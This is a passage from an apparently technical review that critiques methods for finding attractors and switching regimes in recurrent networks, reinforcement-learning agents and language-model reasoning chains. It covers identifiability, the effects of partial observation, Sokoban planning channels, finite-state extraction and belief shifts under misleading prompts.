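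In one task, a network had to remember whether the last signal on each of three channels was +1 or −1, so there were eight possible memories. A network trained in the ordinary way had a stable fixed point for each memory, with saddles between them. The jointly trained network also had eight fixed points, but they were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Joint training was supposed to reveal the network's structure but had changed it, since Smith and colleagues got the same result when they began joint training from the weights of an ordinary network.

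Both solutions work because the task requires only short memories. Each channel carries a new signal on two-thirds of the steps, so the chance that a given channel goes ten steps without one is less than 1 in 50,000. With an eigenvalue of 0.975, a displacement keeps 78% of its size over ten steps, so a network can easily hold a memory for that long without an attractor.

In another task, the network received two noisy streams, labelled motion and colour, and a cue indicated which one to add up. The joint method found two line attractors, one for each cue. Changing the cue replaced one attractor with the other, much as a change of input replaces the stable states in Voina and colleagues' worm model. Ordinary training produced essentially the same solution, so the joint method did not distort the network here.

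Smith and colleagues also built the method into a model of 202 neurons recorded from a monkey making 108 kinds of reaching movement. The model was free to switch between linear rules, but it described every step of every trial with a single rule, made up mostly of rotations. This result makes it easier to believe the method when it finds several regimes.

### Attractors in decision networks

The way a network learns can affect its attractors. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, compared supervised learning, which gives the network the correct output at each step, with reinforcement learning, which gives it only rewards. In the main task, each network received two noisy stimuli and a cue indicating which one was relevant, and had to report that stimulus's direction after a delay. A simpler task had no cue.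 For each combination of task and learning method, they trained an ensemble of 250-unit networks, each until it reached 95% accuracy.

Kononov and colleagues found the attractors by leaving the stimulus on for longer than usual, until the activity settled into a lasting pattern. Each unit outputs its total input, or zero if that input is negative, so the network follows an exactly linear rule as long as the same units stay active. If the largest eigenvalue of this rule had a magnitude below 1, they counted the attractor as a stable fixed point. If the leading eigenvalues were a complex pair with a magnitude above 1, they counted it as quasi-periodic, meaning the activity keeps circling without ever exactly repeating.

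An eigenvalue with magnitude above 1 shows that a fixed point is unstable, but not where the activity goes after leaving it. As the activity spirals outwards, units fall silent or become active, which changes the linear rule and can keep the activity within bounds. The long-run activity could be a limit cycle, quasi-periodic motion or chaos, so the eigenvalues need to be checked against it.

In the networks trained by reinforcement, two stable fixed points held the final decision. Accuracy rose above chance as this pair appeared during training. Supervised networks could also develop such a pair. This is a clear case of the arrangement proposed in the small worm model, with two attractors matched to two behaviours.

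Networks trained by the two methods responded differently to the stimulus before the decision. Supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point, while reinforcement-trained networks often oscillated, especially when the stimulus was weak, and more often if their initial weights were drawn from a wider range. Kononov and colleagues report these results as shares of all the attractors in each ensemble, so a few networks with many oscillations each could count for as much as many networks with a few each.

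They argue that the oscillations help networks weigh ambiguous evidence, but they did not suppress the oscillations to see whether performance fell. Supervised networks reach 95% accuracy mostly without them, so the task doesn't require them. An oscillation might not develop in a normal trial, because growth can be slow. With eigenvalues of size 1.02, for example, a displacement takes 35 steps to double. Still, agents in mazes and games also learn from rewards, so it would be unwise to look only for fixed points in them.

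Inputs can remove attractors, as the control pulses do in the six-parameter worm model. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to remember two bits and found four stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits. An input to one channel removed two of them.

### Inferring the rule from activity alone

A switching model fitted to recorded activity does not use F, even if the weights are available. Whether it can recover the true mechanism depends first on whether it is identifiable, meaning that no two versions of the model produce the same data unless they differ only in harmless ways, such as having the names of two regimes swapped.

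This can fail even in a simple case. Suppose one regime produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2. Two equally common regimes, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, would produce the same distribution. If the numbers are drawn independently, no amount of data can show which description is right. Bell curves don't have this problem, because no finite mixture of different bell curves is itself a bell curve.

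*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to switching models in which the next state depends on one or more earlier states. If the state is observed directly and each regime follows a suitable nonlinear rule with Gaussian noise, the data determine the number of regimes and their rules. If the state is observed only through another function, as in calcium recordings, one can recover its coordinates, except for their order and scale, under further conditions on the noise and the functions.

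These results assume that a switching model produced the data, so they can't show that a system switches. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues warn that, without identifiability, contradictory models can fit the data equally well. An identifiable model can also mislead if it is the wrong kind of model for the system.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions for using interventions to recover the hidden state up to an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch, shear or rotate the state space. The conditions cover recordings in which some channels are left out during stimulation, as long as the data also include transitions without stimulation. An affine match is enough for finding attractors, because the transformation preserves the number of fixed points and their eigenvalues.

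### Attractors created by missing units

Even a good model can find an attractor that isn't there if it is fitted to too few of a network's units. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, built two networks that add up an input over time, one with a line attractor and one with a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and then fades. The chain holds the input while the signal travels along it, but it has no slow direction, and all the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero.

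Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained what looked like a line attractor. In each, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next slowest. Earlier work had treated a ratio of 2 as a sign of a line attractor.

In a system that updates in discrete time steps, a five-dimensional linear model whose eigenvalues are all zero loses all trace of its earlier state within five steps. To imitate a long chain, the small model therefore needs an eigenvalue close to 1, which the chain doesn't have. When the original network had symmetric connections, Qian and colleagues recovered real line attractors and found no false ones. In nonlinear networks with one-way or otherwise asymmetric connections, recording only some of the units could also create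 false stable points and limit cycles.

Slower processes require recordings of more neurons. For a simple system with two stable states, Dinc and colleagues calculate that the error in the inferred growth rate is proportional to the system's timescale divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A process ten times slower would therefore need about a hundred times as many recorded neurons for the same accuracy. This scaling holds only while the recording covers a small part of the network.

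Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but if they keep only a few principal components, they are again fitting the model to partial data. A five-dimensional model can't contain a long chain, no matter how many units went into the PCA. Refitting with more components can show whether the slow direction remains.

Similar doubts apply to claims about animals. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* infers a line attractor in mice from a fitted model and acknowledges that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons.

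### Testing the methods on known systems

One way to test a method is to apply it to simulated activity from a system with known equations. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated datasets and quality measures for this purpose. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* builds on an earlier version of the toolkit. It compares the fixed points and timescales of networks trained on a task with those of models fitted to the networks' activity. The fitted models could match the activity and still have the wrong timescales.

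*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar failure with a simulated zebrafish. A model with no constraints on its connections largely failed to capture the influence of one group of neurons on another, and compensated with false connections within the second group. When the researchers pushed the model into an extreme state, it oscillated on the way back, unlike the true circuit. They gave a second model information about which connections between the groups existed, but not their strengths. This model recovered the pattern of strengths and returned from the extreme state almost exactly as the true circuit did.

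*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests models on a classic set of equations for a neuron's electrical activity, giving the models only the current and voltage. It concludes that a model can recover the system's hidden states without recovering the dynamics that govern them.

### A rotation that looks like four regimes

A false regime can appear even in a simple system with no missing units. For example, a point might move round a circle at 6° per step, with random variation of about 2° per step. It completes a lap in about 60 steps, never stops, and follows the same rule throughout.

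If a hidden Markov model with four states is fitted to this activity, each state covers about a quarter of the circle and an average visit lasts 15 steps. The probability of staying in the same state at each step is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93. The states are persistent and easy to identify from the activity. If the system's behaviour depends on its position in the cycle, the states will match the behaviour as well.

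The data do not favour four states over any other number. Visits would last 10 steps with six states and 20 steps with three, and the probability of staying in a state would be 0.90 and 0.95 respectively.

The current regime is also a poor predictor of the point's next position. Predicting from the regime alone gives an R² of about 0.81. Assuming the point stays where it is gives 0.988, and a single linear rule that rotates it by 6° gives 0.999.

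The lengths of the visits also reveal the rotation. In a hidden Markov model with a staying probability of 14/15, 7% of visits last a single step and about 14% last 30 steps or more, whereas every visit by the rotating point lasts close to 15 steps.

| | Random switching among four attractors | Noisy rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average visit | 15 steps | 15 steps |
| Probability of staying | 0.93 | 0.93 |
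| Standard deviation of visit length | 14.5 steps | About 1.3 steps |
| Effect of a small push | Activity returns to the same fixed point | Activity stays ahead or behind on the circle |
| Stable fixed points | One in each regime | None |

### Controls for a claim of switching

Shuffling the time steps is a poor control because it destroys persistence in any slowly changing signal, so the rotation would easily pass this test. A better control keeps the slow changes but removes the switching. Researchers can fit one linear rule to the recording, simulate new activity from it, and repeat the whole analysis on the simulated activity, including PCA and the choice of the number of regimes. If the simulated regimes last about as long as the real ones, the persistence of the real ones is not evidence of switching.

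A single linear rule is too weak a baseline when activity follows an uneven loop. The bead on a ring that slows down in two places has no separate regimes, yet several linear rules could predict its motion better than one. The switching model should therefore also be compared with a smooth nonlinear model of similar size, on recordings that weren't used to fit either model. Irregular visit lengths aren't enough to show that there are attractors, since the chaotic worm model produces them without any.

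A claim that the regimes are attractors needs more evidence. If the weights are available, researchers can search for fixed points with the input held at a realistic value and check whether the activity ever goes near the stable ones. They can also run the push test that has not yet been done in the worm, by giving two copies of the network the same inputs and pushing only one. Pushes of the same size in random directions show whether the direction matters or any large enough push would have the same effect.

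The analysis should also be tested on systems whose dynamics are known, including a rotation and a feedforward chain. If it finds attractors in those too, then finding them in a trained agent is very weak evidence that the agent has them.

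## Game-playing agents with recurrent memory

Most of the small networks in the previous section received inputs that their own outputs couldn't change. A game-playing agent is more like a worm, because each action affects what it observes next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained many such agents and found that in nearly all of them, the hidden state went round a loop once the agent had settled on a way of playing.

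Some agents had to cross mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, seeing only the nine squares around them. Others played arcade-style games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, with the screen image as input. The agents used plain recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba, a newer design that trains faster on long sequences. Li and colleagues trained some agents with policy gradients, which adjust the weights to make rewarded actions more likely, and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and shift them towards the changes that score best.

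Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. At the end of an episode, the game put the agent back at the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had just learned. A maze agent typically took about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. It then repeated that route, and its hidden state went round its loop about once per episode. The loop closed in the full state space, not just in a plot of a few principal components, with the start and end of a lap only about 0.00001 apart.

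### Do the loops attract?

Li and colleagues treat the agent and the game as a single system with state x = (s, h), where s is the state of the game and h is the agent's hidden state. Between resets, s and h change together. At a reset, s returns to its starting value while h keeps its current one. A loop in this joint state means the agent returns to the same place with the same memory.

To test whether the loops attract nearby states, they ran two copies of the system from almost the same state and measured the distance δ between them. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is essentially

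λ = ln(δ_K/δ₀)/K,

where δ₀ is the distance at the start and δ_K is the distance K steps later. They used 1,000 steps. If the distance shrinks by 1% per step, λ is about −0.01, and after 1,000 steps the copies are about 23,000 times closer than they were. A positive λ means that small differences grow.

Li and colleagues show that the indicator was mostly negative for trained agents and positive for networks with random weights, for a GRU in mazes and for a GRU and Mamba in the game Jumper. The random networks are a weak comparison, because whether a plain recurrent network amplifies small differences depends on the size of its weights. An untrained network with small enough weights would have a negative indicator too.

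They also perturbed the hidden state more strongly by adding random noise at one step. In the mazes and most of the Procgen games, the activity soon returned to its loop. In Bossfight and Bigfish, it often wandered for much longer. Enemies, projectiles and fish keep moving in these games whatever the agent does, so its observations rarely repeat.

This shows that activity returns to its loop after a push, but not how far it can be pushed before it settles into a different one, so it is only half of the push test. Nobody has run that test on the worm.

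### A rhythm supplied by the game

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the resets. An agent that keeps returning to the same start and taking the same route sees the same observations in the same order. If the network also contracts, meaning each step brings nearby hidden states closer together, the hidden state settles into a repeating path in response to these repeated observations.

A single unit shows how little the network has to contribute. Let

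hₜ₊₁ = 0.8hₜ + oₜ,

where the observation o is 1 on every tenth step and 0 otherwise. Wherever h starts, it ends up jumping to 1.12 with each pulse and fading to 0.15 before the next one. Its Lyapunov indicator is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, and it recovers from any push. Add another unit that fades at a different rate, and the two together trace a closed loop in the plane. Yet this network has no rhythm of its own. If o is held at 0.1, h moves to 0.5 and stays there.

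The sign of the indicator also suggests that the rhythm comes from outside the network. When a system produces its own limit cycle, a push along the loop is never undone, just as a clock set a minute fast stays a minute fast, so the indicator for that push would be close to zero. A driven network resynchronizes with its input, so its indicator can be clearly negative in every direction. The test probably measures this recovery, because a tiny push will seldom change an action, so both copies will see the same observations.

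If every step multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most c, with c below 1, then a full period of T steps multiplies it by at most cᵀ, so only one repeating path is possible. Li and colleagues checked for this contraction by computing eigenvalues at 50 points along one maze agent's loop, and all had negative real parts. But they treated the network's steps as continuous motion, so an eigenvalue of −1.5 in the stepped network would pass their check even though it makes disturbances grow by half at each step. The Lyapunov indicator is better evidence of contraction.

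Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the network doesn't contract everywhere. They started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states and fed each copy the same repeating observations. The copies settled into many different stable loops, whereas they would all have ended on the same path if the whole state space contracted. On most of these loops, the agent's actions would not have produced the observations it was receiving. Li and colleagues call these mismatched loops ghost orbits (unrelated to the ghost attractors described earlier). They would not last in a real game, because the agent's actions would soon lead to different observations.

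A loop can therefore last only if the hidden state produces actions that lead to observations that keep the hidden state on the loop. The attractor is a property of the agent and the game together. Searching the network's weights alone would either miss it or find it along with many spurious orbits.

In Kato and colleagues' immobilised worms, by contrast, neurons kept running through the command sequence without any such external rhythm. The equivalent experiment for an agent would be to freeze the screen. By Li and colleagues' argument, a contracting network should then settle at a fixed point, because a constant observation is a repeating one with a period of one step. If the hidden state kept circling, the agent would have something like the worm's internal sequence. The experiment would be easy, and we would learn more about the likeness to the worm from it than from further examples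 of loops.

### Similar routes, neighbouring loops

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents that took similar routes had loops that lay close together, using 20,000 samples for each type of agent. They represented each loop by its average hidden state, and each route by a map that was brightest along the path and faded with distance, so that similar routes had similar maps.

| Agent | Correlation between route distances and loop distances |
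|---|---|
| Mamba, mazes | 0.95 |
| Mamba, Jumper | 0.85 |
| GRU, Jumper | 0.75 |

They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two datasets correlate most. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for the first ten pairs of directions. For comparison, they generated random hidden states that would lead to the same actions, and the correlations for these fell sharply after three pairs.

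That control used random states with no connection to the observations, so it can't rule out the most obvious explanation for the match. Similar routes produce similar observations, and almost any network that responds smoothly to its input would turn these into similar hidden states. An untrained network fed the same observations would have been a fairer comparison, and might have shown much of the same match.

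A further experiment is more convincing because it changed the agent's memory. When Li and colleagues gave a GRU agent the hidden state of one that had already settled in the maze, it needed about 50 steps instead of 250. The agent did just as well when they kept only the hidden-state directions that best matched behaviour and randomised the rest. When they randomised those directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. These directions therefore hold the route, regardless of what explains their tidy geometry.

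An observer who can read them could tell which route a settled agent is about to repeat, and could predict its next action from the position along the loop. This doesn't help during the first 250 steps, when the agent is still exploring and a prediction would be most useful.

### Agents that are not reset

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested tasks without resets, and suggest that agents there might have fixed points or chaotic attractors instead. There is some evidence of chaos. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the long-run version of the Lyapunov indicator in simulated bodies controlled by three standard types of trained agent. It was positive for all three types when the body was a walker or a running cheetah, so small disturbances grew. Although walking and running are highly repetitive, training didn't produce a loop that absorbed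 every small disturbance. Two of the three types normally have no recurrent memory, so this result is more about the joint system of agent and body than about hidden states.

An older study by Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, found loops within single episodes. They trained 14 agents to find the source of an odour carried by a changing wind, and analysed the best five. Each agent had 64 recurrent units and sensed only the wind and the odour at its own position. The agents behaved much like flying insects. They surged forward in the plume, swept across the wind soon after losing it, and spiralled or zigzagged if they stayed lost for more than about a second.

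Five to eight principal components accounted for 90% of the variance in the hidden state. In four of the five agents, the hidden state followed a path like a limit cycle when the agent was lost and a funnel-shaped path when it was tracking the plume. Singh and colleagues used the time since the agent last smelled the odour to set the boundaries between behaviours, and the hidden state also encodes that time. Some separation between the behaviours in state space is therefore expected, as it was in the worm when AVA supplied both the labels and much of the signal.

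A search for fixed points in the agents' networks found none. But for any constant input, a network of this kind must have at least one, by Brouwer's theorem, because its update is continuous and keeps every unit between −1 and 1. Either the search missed it or the activity never went near it, perhaps because it was unstable. All five agents also had a real eigenvalue above 1 in their recurrent weights, so small disturbances grow when the activity and input are near zero. These networks therefore don't contract everywhere, and they might oscillate even without a rhythmic input.

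The loops in lost agents show that resets aren't necessary for looping, but the environment could still be driving the loops. An agent senses the wind relative to its own body, so the wind seems to turn as the agent spirals. Holding the sensed wind constant would show whether the loops depend on this apparent turning.

The hidden state's contents help to predict behaviour. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an agent's next action from its current observations. Adding the agent's heading, the time since it last smelled the odour and two running averages of the smell raised the accuracy by 10% to 18%. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), also reported that in four of the five agents, the hidden state took longer to reach the lost region after the agent left the plume than to reach the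 tracking region after the agent found it again. This makes sense because the odour is patchy, so one whiff is good evidence of a plume but a short gap is poor evidence that the plume has gone. The delay also gives an observer a little warning before an agent starts its lost behaviour.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents over much longer lives. The agents had 512-unit GRUs and lived on a 96 × 96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. An agent earned reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. It first explored in widening loops around its starting point, and later went straight back to places where it had found food.

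Simmons-Edler and colleagues borrowed methods from the study of animal behaviour. One was a regression that predicted which food patch an agent would return to, using what it had experienced there up to 50 steps before it ate. Agents preferred patches they had visited more recently and where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. An observer could use the regression to rank likely destinations, but not to predict the agent's path to them. The regression needs only a record of the agent's experience, so it would work without access to the hidden state.

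In agents given extra training to report their own position, a linear decoder could also read the agent's position from its hidden state better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Without that training, the decoder did no better than chance. Decoding future positions is weak evidence that the agent has a plan, because its present position already helps predict its later ones. For example, an agent near the edge of the world is likely to be nearer the middle later. Comparing this decoder with one given only the agent's true present position would show how much the hidden state adds.

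These agents would be a good place to look for loops without resets. They ate about once every 95 steps, so hunger might create a rhythm, but it would be irregular because it depends on what they find.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied the same kind of recurrent agent that plays it, whose three layers run three times before each move. Its memory contains about 19,000 numbers, arranged on the same 10 × 10 grid as the puzzle.

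*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that the agent forms plans and that changing them changes its behaviour. The agent seems to build each plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a linear probe predicted the direction in which a box would leave each square, up to 50 steps ahead, with more than 90% accuracy.

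Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the agent's plan directly from its memory, without a probe. The memory is divided into channels, each with one number per square, and many channels stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased the 59 channels that hold the plan, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 plan channels chosen at random. By editing the channels for box and agent movements, they made the agent take a different action in 88% of cases.

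A model with a few attractors could not describe such a plan. A box that has to go three squares right and three squares down on open floor has 20 shortest routes, and four such boxes have 160,000 combinations of routes, before counting the order in which the agent pushes them. A switching model with five regimes might learn to distinguish pushing a box from walking to the next one, and might even get a good one-step R², but we could not tell from it where the boxes were going.

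When a box has two equally good routes, both are active at first. The channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the route with slightly stronger activity soon suppresses the other. The two possible outcomes are something like a pair of attractors at a smaller scale. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two of these channels, both routes stayed active. The agent's plan contains many small choices like this, one wherever two routes compete. The agent also stores later moves in separate long-term channels that aren't part of this competition, so it can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

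The agent's behaviour can also look simpler than its hidden state. At the start of a level, it sometimes paces in a circle and returns to the same position. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The hidden state doesn't return to where it started, so an observer who saw only the pacing might mistake it for a limit cycle. Extra time to compute helps the agent, since making it wait six steps before moving raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%.

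### Turning an agent into a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is a list of states with a rule for moving between them. In the type used here, each state specifies an action, and the next observation determines which state follows. Like a switching model, it describes an agent by discrete states, but it has no motion within a state and no probabilities.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a method for extracting finite state machines from trained agents. The method adds one small network that compresses the agent's hidden state into a short code of discrete values, and another that does the same for observations. Each hidden-state code that occurs during play becomes a state of the machine. In two test environments where the researchers already knew the correct machine, the method recovered it.

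In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) applied the method to seven Atari games and three control tasks. They looked for decision points, which are states where the observation affects what happens next, and reduced each one to a single branch if doing so didn't lower the score much.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning |
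|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180, 172 |

The agent could play all seven Atari games just as well without seeing the screen. The games were deterministic, so a fixed list of actions was enough. Balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft still required the agent to respond to its observations.

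A count of an agent's internal states depends partly on how one simplifies it, as does the number of regimes in a switching model. A standard algorithm can reduce each machine to the smallest one that behaves the same way on the recorded play. For Boxing, this cut 1,274 states to 19, but all 19 were decision points, whereas the original machine had none. The large machine keeps its place in the list by moving to a new state at each step, while the small one reuses its states and has to use the observations to keep its place. Danesh and colleagues also found that the smallest machines put very different game situations into the same state.

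When a machine fits, it predicts exactly the next action for each possible observation and the whole sequence between decision points. In Boxing, the current state was enough to predict the rest of the game. Random events in the game would make the predictions much less reliable, because the agent would soon reach states and observations that never occurred in the recordings.

### Hidden states as value gradients

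Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose a continuous description that has no list of states at all. In control theory, the value function gives the lowest total cost an agent can expect from its present situation. Its gradient shows how that cost would change if some part of the situation, such as a joint's speed, were slightly different. An agent that knows the gradient knows which way to push. If a push u costs ½Ru² and changes the situation at a rate gu, the best push is

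u = −gλ/R,

where λ is now the gradient. With g = 1, R = 2 and a gradient of 3, the agent should push with a strength of −1.5.

Leeftink and colleagues argue that a recurrent agent's hidden state can play the role of this gradient. The hidden state is usually thought to estimate the parts of the situation that the agent can't see. In the simplest control problems, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the gradient is a matrix multiplied by the state, so a linear decoder that finds one will find the other. A test that distinguishes between the two views therefore has to use a nonlinear task.

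The agent had to bring a simplified model neuron to rest when its voltage was oscillating in a limit cycle, and it could observe only the voltage. The researchers computed 500 ideal solutions and tried to predict the ideal gradient from the hidden states of six types of network. The true state of the system predicted the gradient with an R² of 0.87, so only a higher score would show that a network held more than an estimate of the state. When the networks were trained on reward alone, their scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and only one type was clearly above 0.87.

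Leeftink and colleagues then added a training objective that pushed the hidden state towards the gradient. Five of the six network types now scored between 0.915 and 0.95. The same objective improved the performance of three types of network on two simulated humanoid robots, though one of them gained little. So the theory describes something useful for a hidden state to contain, but most ordinary agents in this test didn't show it unless trained to.

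An observer who could read the gradient would know the direction and strength of the agent's next push, and how a small disturbance would change it. For a walking robot, that may be more useful than a label such as "walking forward". To know where the robot was heading, the observer would also need a model of how its body and surroundings would respond.

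## Switching models fitted to language-model reasoning

Two studies of language models that write out their reasoning treat each sentence as one time step and the model's activity at the sentence's last token as its state. Carson and Reisizadeh asked whether a few regimes can describe this activity. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues compared the regimes in ordinary language models with those in versions trained to reason.

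Carson and Reisizadeh chose sentences because activity moved orders of magnitude farther between sentence ends than between neighbouring tokens. That is hard to reconcile with *The Geometry of Thought*, which reports that successive token-to-token movements point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). A series of unrelated points would give −0.5, because a step out to an unusual point is usually followed by a step back, so −0.4 is poor evidence for the oscillation the paper describes. If each token's state kept a fifth of the previous state's deviation from the average and the rest were fresh noise, the cosine would be −0.4, but sentence ends would be only about 12% farther apart than neighbouring tokens. The two studies used different language models, which may explain some of the conflict.

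### Four regimes in eight language models

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 chains of thought from eight language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The chains contain about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next, or about four per chain. This is very short for a study of switching, because a regime with a staying probability of 0.8 lasts five steps on average, longer than a typical chain.

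They also discarded every step shorter than a minimum length, to remove what they considered jitter. But activity moves least near a stable state, so the filter removes the steps most useful for finding one. In a recording of the ball in two valleys, it would delete the time spent on the valley floors and keep the crossings.

Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted a single linear rule to the remaining steps. Its errors formed several clusters, which suggested that one rule was not enough, so they settled on four regimes in a space of 40 principal components. The four linear rules have 6,560 parameters in total, compared with six for the whole worm model. They then removed parts of the switching model to see how much each contributed.

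| Version | One-step R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a constant push | 0.35 |

The gap between 0.74 and 0.58 is the fairest measure of what switching adds, because both versions use the same 40 components. Elsewhere, the paper gives the full model's score as 0.68 without explaining the difference, so the gain from switching is between 0.10 and 0.16, less than the comparison with 0.51 suggests. The version in the last row repeats the present state and adds a constant, so its low score shows that slow change alone does not account for the result.

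The scores may not measure forecasting. A forecast has to choose the regime before the next sentence is known. Carson and Reisizadeh's formula does this, but they say they inferred the regimes with the forward–backward algorithm, which normally uses the whole chain, including later sentences. Choosing the regime in hindsight can make pure noise look predictable. Suppose each new value is drawn at random from a bell curve, and one regime covers values above the average and another covers those below it. Knowing the regime then gives an R² of 0.64, even though the values can't be forecast. Two regimes would inflate the score much less in 40 dimensions, but the regimes here came from clusters in the errors that the forecast is supposed to reduce, which could make the inflation larger.

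Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes are phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops. These names are interpretations, because they report no test that labelled the sentences by kind and checked which regime each kind fell into. When they ran the fitted model on its own, its simulated chains matched the real ones in jump size, autocorrelation and time spent in each regime. They give no eigenvalues or fixed points for the four rules, so the regimes could be stable states or just stretches of a path.

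### Moving the rules to another language model

The fitted rules transfer much better to new tasks than to new families of language model. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on school maths problems scored 0.73 on the same kind of problem, 0.65 on questions that need a strategy and 0.62 on common-sense questions. On Mistral-7B, the same rules scored 0.48 on the maths problems and 0.37 on the strategy questions. Scores fall less when the new model is a smaller one from the same family. When Carson and Reisizadeh applied rules fitted to Gemma-7B to other models, using the same set of questions, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.55 on Gemma-2B and to 0.33 on Llama-2-13B.

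It is puzzling that the rules worked at all in another family. A state has 8,192 numbers in Llama-2-70B and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, so a rule for one model can't be applied to the other without matching their directions. Carson and Reisizadeh don't describe a way to do this. If they ran PCA separately on each language model and paired the components by rank, the first component in one might be unrelated to the first in the other. The low scores might then reflect a poor match between coordinates, even if the dynamics were similar.

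### Predicting a change of belief

Carson and Reisizadeh's second experiment is closer to the worm model because it has two lasting states and an outside input that drives switches between them. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B reasoned about twelve misinformation themes, including public health and pseudoscience, in chains of about 50 sentences, which left far more time for switching than in the first experiment. Some chains contained only neutral questions, and others included misleading prompts at preset points.

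At each step, they asked the language model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

For example, if the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. In most chains, the score either stayed near 0 or rose sharply towards 1. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore used three regimes: rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it. The 40 components captured about 87% of the variance this time.

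The switching model predicted whether a chain would end in acceptance with an accuracy of 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. The simpler baselines have accuracies of 0.62 to 0.78 in the paper's text but 0.52 to 0.68 in its results table, so the size of the switching model's advantage depends on which figures are used. The baselines' scores for predicting the next state also differ. A small recurrent network has an R² of 0.57 to 0.58 in the text and 0.46 to 0.48 in the table, while the switching model has about 0.7 in both.

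The paper doesn't compare its forecasts with those of a rule that only checks whether a chain contains misleading prompts, an obvious baseline that might predict the outcome quite well. It also doesn't state at which sentence the forecast begins, which matters because the outcome is much easier to predict after the belief score has jumped than before.

In simulations, Carson and Reisizadeh represented each misleading prompt as a fixed displacement of the state. The simulated beliefs rose and levelled off much like the real ones, and without the displacements the rapid shifts disappeared. The displacements resemble the control pulses in the six-parameter worm model. Those pulses end, but the prompt stays in the text, where the model can attend to it at every later sentence, so the score may stay high because the prompt is still present. To test this, one could wait until the score has risen,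 delete the prompt and any sentences that repeat its claim, and see whether the score falls again.

### What reasoning training changes

Harrasse and colleagues compared four pairs of language models. Three pairs each consisted of a base model with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and a version of it trained on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. The fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B. They gave the models questions from three sets of maths problems and from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

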